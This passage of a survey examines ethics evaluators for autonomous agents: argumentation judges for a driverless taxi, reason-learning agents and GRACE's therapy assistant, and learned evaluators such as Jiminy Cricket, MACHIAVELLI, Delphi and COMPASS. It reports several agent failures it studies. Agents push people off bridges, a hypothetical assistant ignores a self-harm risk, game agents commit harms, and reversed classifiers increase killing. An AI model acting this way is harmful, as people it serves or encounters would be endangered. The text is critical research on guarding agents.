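2. It merges them, and the attacks between them, into one diagram.
3. It computes the grounded extension and checks whether the norm is in it. If the norm's status is undecided, a ranking of the stakeholders breaks ties between arguments that attack each other.
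4. It returns −1 if the norm is in the extension and the agent has not complied with it, and 0 otherwise.

In the example, the driverless taxi has stopped on a city road beside an almost empty car park to pick up a customer. Its raw state includes a speed of 0 km/h, an urban area, a road surface, the time 16:23, service hours from 8:00 to 19:00, GPS data and an image of the surroundings.

The judge first turns this state into facts. The speed of 0 becomes "stopped", the surface becomes "on the road" and the time becomes "in service". The other facts are that the vehicle is a taxi, it is in a city, there is hardly any traffic, and the nearest car park is at most 40 metres away and has at least ten free spots.

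The two avatars then build arguments from the facts by means of constitutive norms. For the ban on stopping on the road, they produce:

| Argument | Avatar | Facts it needs | What it attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping on the road is forbidden | both | on the road | nothing |
| The vehicle is a taxi | taxi company | is a taxi | the ban |
| There is a parking spot nearby | law enforcement | car park within 40 metres, at least ten free spots | "The vehicle is a taxi" |

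The stored diagram contains two more arguments against the taxi's exception, one from the taxi company (that the taxi is out of service) and one from law enforcement (that the road is a high-speed road). The facts support neither in this case, so the judge leaves them out.

Nothing attacks the argument about the parking spot, so the judge accepts it and rejects the taxi company's argument. The rejected argument was the only one attacking the ban, so the judge accepts the ban too. The taxi has stopped although the ban applies, so the verdict is −1.

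The judge also evaluates the ban on speeding. The taxi company argues that the limit should not apply when there is no traffic, and law enforcement replies that cities allow no exceptions. The ban still applies, but a stationary taxi complies with it, so this verdict is 0. The judge adds the two verdicts and sends the total, −1, to the learner as a signal.

The judge evaluates only outcomes, so the avatars don't need arguments about probability, such as "it was unlikely that anyone would be hurt", and are easier to write. A reckless manoeuvre that happens to end well receives a 0, but the learner tries the manoeuvre many times in training, and its estimate reflects the average verdict.

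If the debate about a norm remains undecided after the tie-break, the judge treats the norm as rejected, which always favours the agent. This default is questionable for norms that protect people from injury, though it may be reasonable for parking rules.

The ranking of stakeholders also matters only when two arguments attack each other. Suppose the taxi company added the argument "the customer has heavy luggage" and had it attack "there is a parking spot nearby". Law enforcement's avatar has no reply, so the exception for taxis would stand even if law enforcement ranked higher. Under the grounded extension, an unanswered attack succeeds even if it is a poor argument. The stakeholders therefore have to review one another's arguments, or have a supervisor do so, before the judge uses them. Alcaraz calls the way the avatars exchange arguments "pretty naive" and suggests replacing it with a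 proper dialogue protocol.

### When the facts are wrong

Defeasible logic and argumentation both start from facts such as "on the road" or "ghost scared", which have to be extracted from raw observations. Alcaraz lists three ways to do this. The simplest is a fixed test, such as "if the speed is above the limit, add the fact 'speeding'". A function can also generate facts as needed, for example by counting the cars nearby. For images, sound or text, the evaluator needs another AI system, such as a classifier or a language model, which requires more resources and is harder to set up.

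How much harm a wrong fact does varies. Applying the judge's rules for stopping on the road to four possible mistakes gives the following results:

| True situation | Mistake | Correct verdict | Actual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten free spots nearby | counts nine | −1 | 0 |
| Ten free spots nearby | misses that the taxi is on the road | −1 | 0 |
| Ten free spots nearby | misses that the vehicle is a taxi | −1 | −1 |
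| No parking nearby | misses that the taxi is in service | 0 | −1 |

In the first row, an error of one parking spot removes law enforcement's argument, and the exception for taxis stands. The third mistake does no harm because it removes an argument that would have lost anyway. The effect of an error depends on the structure of the debate, so a classifier's overall accuracy is a poor guide to the accuracy of the verdicts. A developer would need to know how often the classifier is wrong about the facts that decide the verdicts.

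The last row shows a further problem. The taxi company's avatar builds the argument "out of service" whenever the fact "in service" is absent, so the judge cannot distinguish a taxi that is off duty from one whose clock has failed. Neufeld describes a similar convention for labelled environments, in which the translator adds the negation of every label missing from the current state. This convention is dangerous with real sensors because, if a car's camera fails to detect a pedestrian, the theory will contain the statement that there is no pedestrian.

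Correct facts can also be insufficient to prevent a violation. Neufeld and colleagues found that Pac-Man sometimes ate a blue ghost in the vegetarian game by reaching a power pellet and the ghost at the same moment. Before the move, the ghost was not yet scared, so the rule against moving towards it did not apply. The move made the ghost scared, and Pac-Man ate it. Neufeld and colleagues compare this to someone who acts unethically because they cannot recognise the act as unethical.

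The researchers used the evaluator's saved reports of each violation to find four places in the maze where Pac-Man might be unable to comply. They added a norm against entering those places when a ghost was close, and the violations stopped. This shows how people can repair an explicit norm store, but they had to see violations first, which is acceptable in a game and much less so in traffic.

The norms also need translating from ordinary language into rules, and according to Neufeld's dissertation, this step can introduce errors too. A rule must apply only in the right circumstances, have the right effect when it does, and interact correctly with all the other rules. These interactions become harder to check as the number of stored rules grows.

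### Extracting norms and exceptions from data

A manufacturer with a budget can write arguments by hand, but ordinary users may lack the time or expertise. Alcaraz therefore proposes extracting users' avatars from records of behaviour. An existing "norm mining" method first identifies the norms, and a new algorithm called ARIA then finds the exceptions.

Alcaraz's review of norm mining shows how difficult the first step is. Methods that infer norms from other agents' behaviour have trouble detecting bans that everyone obeys, because there are no violations to observe. A method that treats all regular behaviour as obligatory will misclassify convenient habits as norms, and may label taking the lift to the tenth floor as a duty. Norms can also be extracted from text. Norms Miner, a tool applied to bug reports in software projects, had a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.74, so about a quarter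 of what it labelled as norms were not norms, and it missed about a quarter of the real ones.

ARIA takes a table of past situations and a record of whether a certain decision followed in each. It turns every possible entry, such as "safety = high", into an argument, and adds a target argument that stands for the decision. It then searches for a diagram of attacks that reproduces the record:

1. It starts with the target alone, which predicts the decision in every case.
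2. It tries adding or removing single attacks, always keeping new arguments connected to the target.
3. It scores each diagram by the number of cases it gets wrong, plus a small fraction for each attack. A more accurate diagram always wins, and among equally accurate ones the simplest wins.

To apply the finished diagram to a new case, ARIA deletes the arguments that do not match the facts and computes the grounded extension. It predicts the decision if the target is in that extension. Since attacks can only count against an argument, ARIA also includes a helper argument that attacks the target, and considerations in favour of the decision attack the helper.

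Alcaraz compared ARIA with a support vector machine, a standard classifier. One variant of ARIA also builds arguments from absent facts, which lets it represent conditions such as "exactly one of these two". Another adds a relation of support between arguments. Each method trained on 70% of the data and was tested on the remaining 30%. The figures are average test accuracies over ten runs.

| Dataset | Support vector machine | ARIA | With absent facts | With support |
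|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in the US Congress | 95.6% | 95.7% | – | 95.9% |
| Breast cancer | 95.1% | 94.4% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Heart disease | 57.8% | 79.3% | 78.7% | 70.7% |
| Iris flowers | 96.0% | 93.3% | 90.9% | 93.5% |
| Wine | 99.1% | 91.7% | 92.4% | 96.7% |
| Thyroid disease | 93.5% | 94.3% | 93.1% | 97.0% |

ARIA averages 91.5% and the support vector machine 89.5%, but ARIA's lead comes entirely from the heart disease data. Without that dataset, the support vector machine averages 95.9% and ARIA 93.9%. Losing two percentage points may be acceptable because people can read ARIA's model.

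However, these datasets are unrelated to norms. The closest test used 200 cases from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people chose whom a driverless car should spare in an accident. Basic ARIA and the variant with support both reached 98.4% on the same test cases, but with different diagrams. In one scenario, the car could spare two people crossing legally or five crossing illegally, and both diagrams produced the verdict to spare the two. Basic ARIA's explanation was that the two were crossing legally and that the number of children was the same on both sides. In the variant's diagram, nothing could override the legal crossing, and the explanation did not include children.

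Two diagrams can fit the data equally well and still contain different exceptions. Someone has to choose between them on grounds other than accuracy. The diagrams are readable, so that person can at least see how they differ.

A deeper difficulty is that ARIA learns from what people did, and a common offence looks the same in the data as an accepted exception. If most taxi drivers stop on the road even when there is a car park next to them, the data will look as if taxis are always exempt. Alcaraz also notes that one dataset may mix groups with different views of the same norm, and cites a study in which people held humans and artificial agents to different moral standards. The thesis evaluates ARIA and π-NoCCHIO separately, and the taxi experiments used hand-written arguments, so it is unclear how well a taxi would behave with extracted ones.

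### Knowledge, computing time and privacy

The main drawback is probably the amount of knowledge that people must write by hand. The taxi example has only two norms, but its avatars need nine further rules to turn facts into arguments, and someone had to choose thresholds such as 40 metres and ten free spots. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* reports that even simple Pac-Man norms can need a substantial number of constraints. Its encoding forbids each direction of movement separately, depending on where the ghosts are. Duties to maintain a condition are even harder to handle, because an agent told to "see to it that the child stays dry" must foresee rain and keep the child indoors. The paper suggests that a logic with a notion of time may suit such norms better.

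Alcaraz proposes that engineers generate as many facts as possible without considering how they will be used, and that the people who write the avatars decide which facts matter. This would help by spreading the work over more people, but it wouldn't reduce the total amount of work.

Computing time is a smaller problem. Alcaraz computed the grounded extension of a diagram with 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks in 6 milliseconds on average. That figure excludes extracting the facts and building the arguments, which could take much longer if a neural network has to interpret images. According to Neufeld, SPINdle, the theorem prover for defeasible logic, can process thousands of rules in less than three seconds. A taxi at 50 km/h travels about 42 metres in three seconds, so processing a large rule base would take too long for driving. Partly for speed, Neufeld and colleagues' translator generates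 constitutive norms only for the current position.

Privacy is a concern mainly for the designs with avatars. Jiminy's avatars have to be on board while the agent operates, so anyone with access to the device could read or change them. A manufacturer may not want to reveal how its product works or what it has agreed with other companies. Stakeholders also can't choose what to disclose and when, as people can in an ordinary negotiation. They may respond by giving their avatars as little information as possible, and the verdicts would then be based on incomplete arguments.

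π-NoCCHIO needs the avatars only during training, so developers can remove them before the taxi goes into service. After an accident, investigators could reconnect them to find out which norms applied, and Alcaraz suggests requiring a warrant for this. The solution is only partial, because whoever runs the training still has access to every avatar. Removing the avatars also loses some advantages of an explicit norm store, because the taxi on the road carries only what it has learned. Nobody can read its norms there, and a new norm has no effect until the developers retrain the taxi.

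## Verdicts derived from reasons taught by a human adviser

Writing norms by hand takes a lot of work, and extracting them from records of behaviour can turn a common offence into an accepted exception. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) instead propose an agent that starts with an empty norm store and fills it as somebody corrects its actions, with statements such as "you should have rescued that person, because they were drowning".

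### Horty's account of reasons

The agent uses a logic that the philosopher John Horty developed. A *normative reason* is a fact that counts in favour of an action. For example, the fact that someone is drowning is a reason to rescue them. Horty represents each reason as a *default rule* X → Y, where X is the fact and Y is what it supports. A *default theory* ⟨W, D, <⟩ consists of the known facts W, the default rules D and a priority ordering <, which may leave some pairs of rules unranked.

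Baum and colleagues apply this to the delivery robot at the narrow bridge, which has two rules:

- WAIT: someone is on the bridge → wait in front of it
- RESCUE: someone is drowning → rescue them

If one person is drowning and another is standing in the way on the bridge, W contains both facts and the fact that the robot cannot wait and rescue at the same time.

The ethics evaluator looks for a set of rules on which the robot could reasonably act. Horty calls any set of rules a *scenario*, and classifies rules relative to it:

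- A rule is *triggered* if its condition follows from the facts and the scenario's conclusions.
- It is *conflicted* if those facts and conclusions rule out what it supports.
- It is *defeated* if a triggered rule of higher priority supports something incompatible.
- It is *binding* if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

A scenario is *proper* if it contains exactly the rules that are binding in it. If the two rules have no ranking, {WAIT} and {RESCUE} are both proper. In {WAIT}, both rules are triggered, but RESCUE is conflicted because a waiting robot cannot carry out the rescue, so only WAIT is binding. The same argument applies to {RESCUE} with the rules swapped. If RESCUE outranks WAIT, it defeats WAIT, and {RESCUE} is the only proper scenario.

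A default theory is much like a theory in defeasible deontic logic, but the two handle conflicts between unranked duties differently. The theorem prover in the Pac-Man experiments derives neither duty, while Horty's framework allows either. Baum and colleagues' robot picks one of the proper scenarios at random, so that it doesn't freeze, and then obeys every rule in it.

### Building a theory from corrections

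After each action, an adviser (the paper's term is "moral judge") can name a duty that the robot neglected and the fact that supported it. The robot then does two things:

1. It adds the rule "fact → duty" to its store, unless the rule is already there.
2. It ranks this rule above every rule in the scenario on which it had acted.

For example, a robot with an empty store ignores a drowning person and delivers its package. The adviser responds with the pair (rescue, drowning), and the robot adds RESCUE. Suppose it later learns WAIT in the same way and then comes to the blocked bridge. If it happens to pick {WAIT}, the adviser sends the pair (rescue, drowning) again. RESCUE is already in the store, so the robot only ranks it above WAIT. From then on, it gives priority to the rescue whenever the two duties conflict.

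This method suits people, who often criticise one another in this way but could rarely write down a complete moral code. It requires consistent advice, however. If another adviser corrected the robot in the opposite direction, each rule would outrank and so defeat the other, and neither would bind. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent advice to future research.

### Tests in the bridge world

Dargasz implemented the idea in 2025 and calls the results "reason-based artificial moral agents". The basic test world is a 7-by-7 grid. People walk along fixed paths, and one of them falls into the water at a dangerous spot. The agent cannot see how long a person in the water has left. Here the agent's duty at the bridge is to avoid pushing anyone off, rather than simply to wait.

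When the duty to rescue applies, the separately trained rescue network takes over from the task policy. Under the ban on pushing, the task policy stays in control, but a filter, or "shield", blocks any move that another network classifies as likely to push someone off.

The adviser was a computer program that already contained both rules and ranked rescuing above not pushing. After 100 episodes of corrections, the agent had stored the same rules and ranking. In 1,000 test episodes, it delivered every package and carried out the rescue in all 631 episodes where someone was in the water. It pushed someone off the bridge 44 times, always when its two duties conflicted, as its ranking required.

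The agent recovered two rules and one ranking from a program that never contradicted itself. These results show that the update procedure works, but they are weak evidence about learning from people.

For comparison, Dargasz trained an agent with a single policy and no norm store. Its reward combined points for deliveries and rescues with a penalty for pushing. The agent delivered every package, carried out the rescue in all 874 episodes where someone was in the water, and pushed nobody. It had learned that someone in the water would survive long enough for it to wait until the bridge was clear. It also went to the dangerous spot in advance and waited for the person to fall in.

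Dargasz considers this overfitting, because the agent relied on peculiarities of one simulation that wouldn't hold elsewhere. Another experiment supports this only partly. When the dangerous spot moved, a single-policy agent completed rescues in 61 of 791 episodes, but a reason-based agent also did poorly, with 99 of 396, probably because its rescue network had also memorised the old spot. The reason-based agent was easier to repair because it needed only a new rescue network, while the single-policy agent needed a newly calculated reward and complete retraining.

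Other failures occurred outside the norm store. In one test, a person stood permanently on one of two bridges. A task policy trained without the shield kept trying to enter that bridge, and the agent made no deliveries in 1,000 episodes. Training with the shield on solved this. But when the person stood on the other bridge instead, the agent pushed them off 438 times in 1,000 episodes without detecting any conflict. It still had the right rule, but the network meant to enforce it had never been trained with a person on that bridge.

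Another limitation was that the reasons ignored probabilities. Dargasz started 1,000 episodes at the blocked bridge, with a 50% chance that a collision would push the person off. When the drowning person had a 10% chance of dying at each step, the agent completed 761 rescues and pushed 456 people off. At 30%, it pushed more people off (450) than it rescued (413). A large enough change in risk should probably reverse an agent's priorities, though a tiny one shouldn't.

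An extension of Horty's framework that lets rules set priorities could help. For instance, a rule could give the ban on pushing top priority whenever some safe move still leaves a good enough chance of rescue. Someone would have to decide what counts as good enough, and Dargasz argues that this moral choice should not fall to the programmer. The thesis proposes this extension but does not test it.

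### GRACE's three modules

GRACE, which Jahn and colleagues presented in January 2026, extends this approach beyond reinforcement learning. At each time step t, its three modules act in turn on the observation o_t:

Φ_perm = MM(o_t)

a_prop = DMM(Φ_perm, o_t)

a_t = Guard(a_prop, Φ_perm, o_t)

The *moral module* (MM), the ethics evaluator, works out which morally relevant facts hold, applies its default theory and outputs Φ_perm, the set of permitted types of action. It can also send its reasons to the next module, which could then learn why a type of action is not permitted.

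The *decision-making module* (DMM), which contains the original agent, proposes a concrete action, a_prop. If the outcome is uncertain, the DMM can estimate how likely the action is to fit a permitted type.

The *guard* either lets the proposal through as a_t or blocks it. If it blocks the proposal, it can request another or suggest one itself. Each module has its own memory, which the equations above leave out.

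GRACE's default rules contain variables. A rule such as "if the patient expresses wish X, follow X" covers every wish, and the moral module fills in X from the conversation. The ranking only orders different rules, so it doesn't rank two contradictory wishes from the same patient that fall under the same rule.

### Matching concrete actions to types

Jahn and colleagues distinguish three levels of action. A *primitive action* is something the agent can do directly, such as dialling a number. A *macro action* is a sequence of primitive actions and the states they lead to. A *macro action type*, such as "report the risk of self-harm", covers every macro action that fits the description. Moral reasons concern macro action types, but an agent performs primitive actions one at a time, so the guard has to judge each primitive action by the sequence it will belong to.

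To solve this in the bridge world, Baum and colleagues assume that for every state and every duty there is a list of the first moves of all sequences that would fulfil the duty. The robot may make any move that is on the lists of all its binding duties, and two duties conflict if their lists have no move in common. Someone has to supply the lists, and Baum and colleagues leave learning them to future work.

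Even with perfect lists, a good first move does not guarantee a good sequence. Dargasz discusses a person who cannot climb out of the water but is in no danger of drowning. Any route that eventually reaches this person counts as a rescue, however roundabout. A robot could therefore keep taking the first step of a new route and never arrive, without breaking its duty at any particular step.

The reason-based agents avoid this because their duty is to rescue people as fast as possible, which leaves only one acceptable move in each state. But this strict definition also creates conflicts. At the blocked bridge, the agent could have waited one step and still arrived in time. Because waiting was not part of the fastest rescue, the agent detected a conflict and pushed the person off. The push therefore resulted from the definition of a rescue as much as from the ranking.

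As one remedy, Dargasz considers splitting the duty to rescue in two. The agent would rank "rescue them before they drown" first, then the ban on pushing, then "rescue them as fast as possible". It would still have to estimate how long the person has before drowning.

The adviser and the agent can also match actions to types differently. The adviser program expected the agent to stay off an occupied bridge and to rescue whoever had fallen in first, but the agent's networks had only learned to avoid collisions and to get everyone out quickly. The adviser therefore sometimes corrected an agent whose reasoning was right, and the agent ignored these corrections.

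When a correction arrives, GRACE's moral module checks whether it had permitted the type of action the adviser wanted. If it had not, it revises its theory. If it had, the decision-making module chose badly and the guard failed to stop it, so the moral module passes the correction on to both. The paper does not specify how they should learn from it.

### The therapy assistant

Jahn and colleagues illustrate GRACE with a hypothetical therapy assistant based on a language model. It starts with two rules:

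- PRIVACY: X is sensitive information → protect X
- WISH: the patient expresses wish X → follow X

WISH outranks PRIVACY. A patient writes that they are going to the park to hurt themselves. The patient's location is sensitive and the message contains no explicit wish, so the only permitted type of action is to protect the location. An effective call to the emergency services would reveal it. The assistant does nothing, and the guard accepts this because it does not reveal the location.

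The adviser then objects that the assistant should have reported the risk, because the harm was foreseeable. The moral module finds that it had not permitted a report, so it adds a third rule:

- REPORT: harm is foreseeable → report it

It ranks REPORT above every rule that the situation had triggered, which in this case means only PRIVACY.

In the example, the assistant learns from a correction to report a risk of self-harm, but only after failing to do so. Dargasz suggests starting an agent with some widely accepted reasons instead of none, which seems essential in a setting like this one.

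In the next case, from the discussion of flattening, the patient also asks the assistant not to intervene, which triggers all three rules. REPORT defeats PRIVACY, but REPORT and WISH are not ranked against each other, so the moral module permits either course. If the decision-making module proposes calling a number to report the risk, the guard checks whether the call counts as reporting the risk. It can reject the call if, for example, the number does not belong to an emergency service.

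One troubling detail of this case is that REPORT and WISH are unranked only because of what happened to come up in the earlier conversation. If the patient had also asked then not to talk about their family, that harmless request would have triggered WISH. The adviser's correction would have ranked REPORT above WISH as well, and the assistant would now have to report. The update ranks the adviser's rule above every other rule that applied, whether or not that rule had anything to do with the mistake.

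Second, REPORT defeats PRIVACY even if the assistant decides not to report. Protecting the location is no longer among the permitted types, and the guard only requires an action to fit one of them. An assistant that follows the patient's wish could therefore reveal the location to anyone, as long as this doesn't count as intervening. Designers could prevent this by letting a reason defeat others only when the agent acts on it.

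### When reasons conflict without a ranking

Jahn and colleagues suggest that the decision-making module could choose between reporting the risk and respecting the patient's wish based on how real the danger is, whether an intervention is likely to succeed, and how each option affects its own task. A good therapist would also consider the first two. But the neural network would weigh them together with the goals of the task, which GRACE was designed to avoid. For example, if training rewarded the network for keeping patients in conversation, that could determine whether it reports the risk.

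The random choice in the earlier design keeps the task from influencing the decision, but the assistant would fail to report a patient's plan to self-harm about half the time. A fixed tie-breaking rule, such as "if someone's life may be at risk, report", would be better. The moral module could also refer the case to a person before the assistant acts, if there is time.

Corrections may not fill the gap, because the adviser responds only to misconduct. If the assistant happens to report the risk and the adviser approves, the ranking is still missing, and the assistant could make the opposite choice in the next conversation. The number of possible gaps also grows quickly, from 3 pairs with three rules to 190 with 20. Most pairs may never conflict, but nobody knows in advance which ones will.

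The separation is therefore only partial. The moral module still rules out every option except the two it permits, and people can see that it had no ranking for those two. They can then tell where the neural network made the decision, which they could not do with a single merged policy, but they cannot see why the network chose as it did.

Even when the theory contains a ranking, its quality depends on who gave the advice. Jahn and colleagues allow the adviser to be a user, an overseer, an expert committee or a collectively agreed constitution. Choosing users is risky because a patient who objected to being reported could teach the assistant to rank WISH above REPORT, and the new ranking would apply to every patient who used the same store. Dargasz recommends involving ethicists and warns against simply adopting public opinion.

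### What exists so far

Dargasz released GRACE's two proof-of-concept implementations in January 2026, one for reinforcement learning and the other for language models. Jahn and colleagues cite them as evidence that the approach is feasible, but their paper includes no measurements from either. They are also developing a complete open-source version.

In the version of the paper published in conference proceedings in July, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) still describe empirical evaluation as future work. Besides the missing measurements already mentioned, they plan to evaluate the extra computation GRACE needs and the quality of its justifications.

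So far, the measurements of this approach come from the bridge world. The largest test used a 9-by-9 grid with three bridges and four moving people. The agent delivered every package in 1,000 episodes and completed the rescue in 568 of the 577 episodes where someone was in the water. It still had only two duties to learn and a program as its adviser.

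## Trained classifiers and language models as ethics evaluators

A learned evaluator takes a description in ordinary language and outputs a verdict, using patterns from many examples of human judgement. It doesn't need the explicit norms or list of facts that the evaluators described so far use. But its norms are as hard to read as those of a merged policy, so people have to test whether it has the ones they want.

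### Jiminy Cricket

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test for such evaluators, built from 25 text adventures that Infocom made in the 1980s. The test is unrelated to the Jiminy advisor. The player types commands such as "open the door", and the game describes what happens. The games reward progress, mostly without regard to morality. In walkthroughs by expert players, 17.2% of the rewarded actions were immoral.

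Annotators spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and labelling the morally relevant events. They graded each event's seriousness from 1 to 3, with murder at 3, theft at 2 and attempted theft at 1. The labels are used to score agents, which normally don't receive them.

The evaluator is a small language model with extra training on everyday moral judgements. It reads each possible action as a short sentence, such as "I open the door", and scores how immoral it is. The agent then lowers the Q-value of any action whose score exceeds a threshold τ:

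Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − γ · 1[f(a) > τ]

Here c is the context, f(a) is the immorality score of action a, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The penalty γ is 10, which is large enough to act as a ban. For example, if attacking a butler has a Q-value of 6 and walking past has a Q-value of 4, flagging the attack lowers its Q-value to −4, so the agent walks past.

| Agent | Immorality per episode | Progress |
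|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2.75 | 0.88% |
| Task policy alone | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Classifier subtracts 0.5 from the reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Classifier lowers the Q-value | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| The annotators' labels lower the Q-value | 0.13 | 3.52% |

Lowering Q-values reduced immoral conduct by 39% with almost no loss of progress, and it helped in 22 of the 25 games. (The paper's text gives 64% and 23 games, which doesn't match its own tables.)

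However, none of these agents got even 4% of the way through the games. They could avoid pointless harm without losing much progress because they rarely reached the places where the game rewards harm. The expert walkthroughs, which finish the games, have an immorality score of 14.12, so a more capable agent would probably have to give up more progress to behave well.

The classifier also received the action without its context, so its input for "I take the lantern" was the same no matter who owned the lantern.

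Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *TextQuests*, later ran language-model agents through the same 25 games with the same harm labels. GPT-5 got 37.8% of the way through on average, or 70.0% with the official hint booklets. Without hints, Grok 4 and o3 made almost equal progress (31.2% and 30.9%), but Grok 4 had a harm score of 30.4 and o3 only 18.7, so agents of similar ability can differ a lot in conduct. These harm scores are not comparable with those from 2021 because the runs lasted up to 500 steps instead of 100. TextQuests tests the models without a separate evaluator, so it measures the values they acquired in training.

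### MACHIAVELLI

In 2023, Pan and colleagues published MACHIAVELLI, a larger benchmark of 134 text games in which the player picks from a list of choices. Its labels cover ethical violations, power-seeking and harm to other characters' well-being. Pan and colleagues also trained an agent with an "artificial conscience", which lowers Q-values much as in Jiminy Cricket.

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, reran this agent on ten of the games and compared it with a method that leaves the task policy unchanged. They trained a separate classifier for each kind of misconduct and mixed its preferences with those of the task policy during play:

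π(a) = (1 − α) P_task(a) + α P_ethics(a)

P_task is the task policy's probability of choosing action a. P_ethics is higher for actions that seem less likely to involve the misconduct, and α sets the weight of P_ethics. The results are scaled so that an agent choosing actions at random scores 100 for misconduct.

| Agent | Points (% of maximum) | Ethical violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
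| Random choice | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Task policy alone | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| Artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| Mixed, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
| Classifier alone, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 88 |

Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method produces more ethical behaviour than the artificial conscience. It does, but at α = 0.5 the improvement was small and mixing lost almost half of the task policy's points, while the artificial conscience kept 93% of them. Mixing is more useful against one particular kind of misconduct. With α = 1, an agent steered away from killing had a killing score of 50, compared with 102 for the artificial conscience.

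The same classifiers can also make an agent worse. When Mujtaba and colleagues reversed the classifiers' direction, the killing score of the agent with the artificial conscience rose from 102 to 163, about the same as the plain task policy's score. Vanderelst and Winfield found the same weakness in their robot.

On average, the classifiers were right in 88.8% of cases and caught 89.6% of the misconduct. Even with these scores, they raised many false alarms, because most actions in the games are harmless. The published scores for the classifier that detects killing imply that nearly nine in ten of its alarms were false. False alarms do little damage when the classifier only shifts probabilities in a game, but a filter that banned every flagged action would block many harmless ones.

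### Delphi and its hybrid

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021, judges everyday situations of all kinds. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million moral judgements, mostly from educated white people in the United States (*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, 2025). It handles some exceptions that nobody wrote down as rules. For example, it rates killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

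On judgements held back from training, Delphi agreed with the human answer 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4 and 60.2% for GPT-3. GPT-3 rose to 82.8% when its prompt included examples. The comparison favours Delphi because it had trained on judgements from the same collection. The scores measure agreement with the people who supplied the answers, so a prejudice they share counts as correct.

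To measure bias, Jiang and colleagues paired each of 38 human rights with each of 213 social groups in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers contradicted 1.3% of the 8,094 statements. The rate was 6.07% for groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor and homeless people. Further training on corrected answers to questions from the public reduced the overall rate to 0.7%.

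According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors to the Delphi website easily obtained racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts, and within days the site added a disclaimer. Jiang and colleagues stress that Delphi predicts what people think and does not prescribe what is right. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) replies that a model which generates moral judgements cannot avoid creating and reinforcing norms. This reply is hard to dispute when Delphi serves as an ethics evaluator, because its predictions of opinion then determine what an agent may do. Researchers have already used Delphi this way, to steer an agent in a text-based game.

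Jiang and colleagues also built a hybrid that adds explicit rules to Delphi. Given a situation such as "mass genocide for greater good", it works as follows:

1. It rewords the situation in several ways and splits it into parts, such as "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good".
2. Delphi rates each version and each part as positive, neutral or negative.
3. Rules based on ten moral principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill", add further ratings. To see which rules apply, the system uses another language model to predict the causes and effects of the action.
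4. A solver looks for ratings that contradict each other and discards some, keeping as much total weight as it can. The majority of the remaining ratings decides the verdict.

In this example, Delphi rates the greater good as positive and genocide as negative, and the final verdict is negative. The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on difficult questions from the public website but 2.0% less accurate on ordinary ones.

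Each rule in this system contributes a rating to a weighted vote, and no rule can block an action by itself. A rule's rating has a weight of 1, while Delphi's rating of the whole situation has a weight of 3. The hybrid therefore can't guarantee that an agent will obey "do not kill". Its main advantage is that people can see which ratings conflicted and change a rule or a weight.

### COMPASS

Evaluators from 2026 are often meant for agents built on language models. *COMPASS* (Dessureault, Iliho Manzi and colleagues, 2026) passes each request to four judges, which cover ethics, legal compliance, energy use and "digital sovereignty" (whether data and technology stay under local control). All four are the same small general-purpose language model, Mistral 7B, with different instructions.

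Each judge receives the main points of a reference document, which takes the place of a norm store, and outputs a score from 0 to 1 with a short explanation. The ethics judge uses the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI. A user can change the values a judge applies by supplying a different document, without retraining.

The paper shows one complete input, which describes a customer-service chatbot in Canada that uses Google Gemini and stores its data in Canada. The input lists France as the model's country, although Google is an American company, and the sovereignty judge relies on such entries as given. The judge scored this input 0.25, or "mostly non-compliant", both with and without the document.

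The document changed only two of the ten ethics scores, one from 1.00 to 0.95 and the other from 0.50 to 0.25. Six of the ten were 0.50 both with and without it. The document had more effect on sovereignty, raising five scores by 0.25, and on compliance, lowering five by 0.25. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because the judge's wording is partly random and the paper gives only one score per condition. Dessureault and colleagues have not yet compared the scores with human judgements, and COMPASS does not yet select or block actions.

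### Springdrift

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) combines a learned score with fixed rules. The agent's operator writes its norms in a file that nobody can change while the agent is running. This protects the norms from a persuasive user, but unlike GRACE, the agent can't learn a new norm from a correction.

When the agent is working on its own, a language model first rates how badly a proposed action departs from what the operator wants. It rates n features, each with an importance and a magnitude of up to 5:

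D′ = Σ (importance × magnitude) / (25n)

If D′ is below 0.35, Springdrift accepts the action. Otherwise, it translates the problem into propositions and compares them with those in the operator's file. Each proposition has a level, such as moral (6000), legal (5000), professional (2000) or operational (100), and a strength, such as "required" or "ought". The proposition with the higher level takes precedence, and strength breaks ties. A second set of rules turns the results into a verdict of prohibited, constrained (the agent must revise its action) or "flourishing" (the agent may go ahead).

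Suppose someone asks the agent to send a report to a client before the operator has reviewed it. Springdrift represents the request by a professional requirement and an operational "ought". It compares each of these with the three norms in the file, which are a professional requirement, a legal requirement and a moral "ought". There is no conflict in one of the six comparisons, and the file's norm prevails in the other five. One rule prohibits any action overridden by a norm at the legal level or above, so the verdict is "prohibited". The operator can read all the comparisons and see that the legal requirement led to this verdict.

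Given the same request, COMPASS would produce one score per judge, each with a short explanation. Nobody could trace a score to any one sentence of the Montreal Declaration, and a second run might give different scores. But a judge might flag a problem that the operator had not thought to write down.

Explicit rules also make mistakes easier to find. Brady's own examples, for instance, read the same rule in two different ways. In another case, the agent must research EU regulation for an internal briefing. All three propositions in the file outrank this task, and one of them is legal, so the rule that blocked the report should block the research too. Brady gives the verdict "flourishing", arguing that the rule applies only when a request overrides the file, but the request to send the report didn't override the file either.

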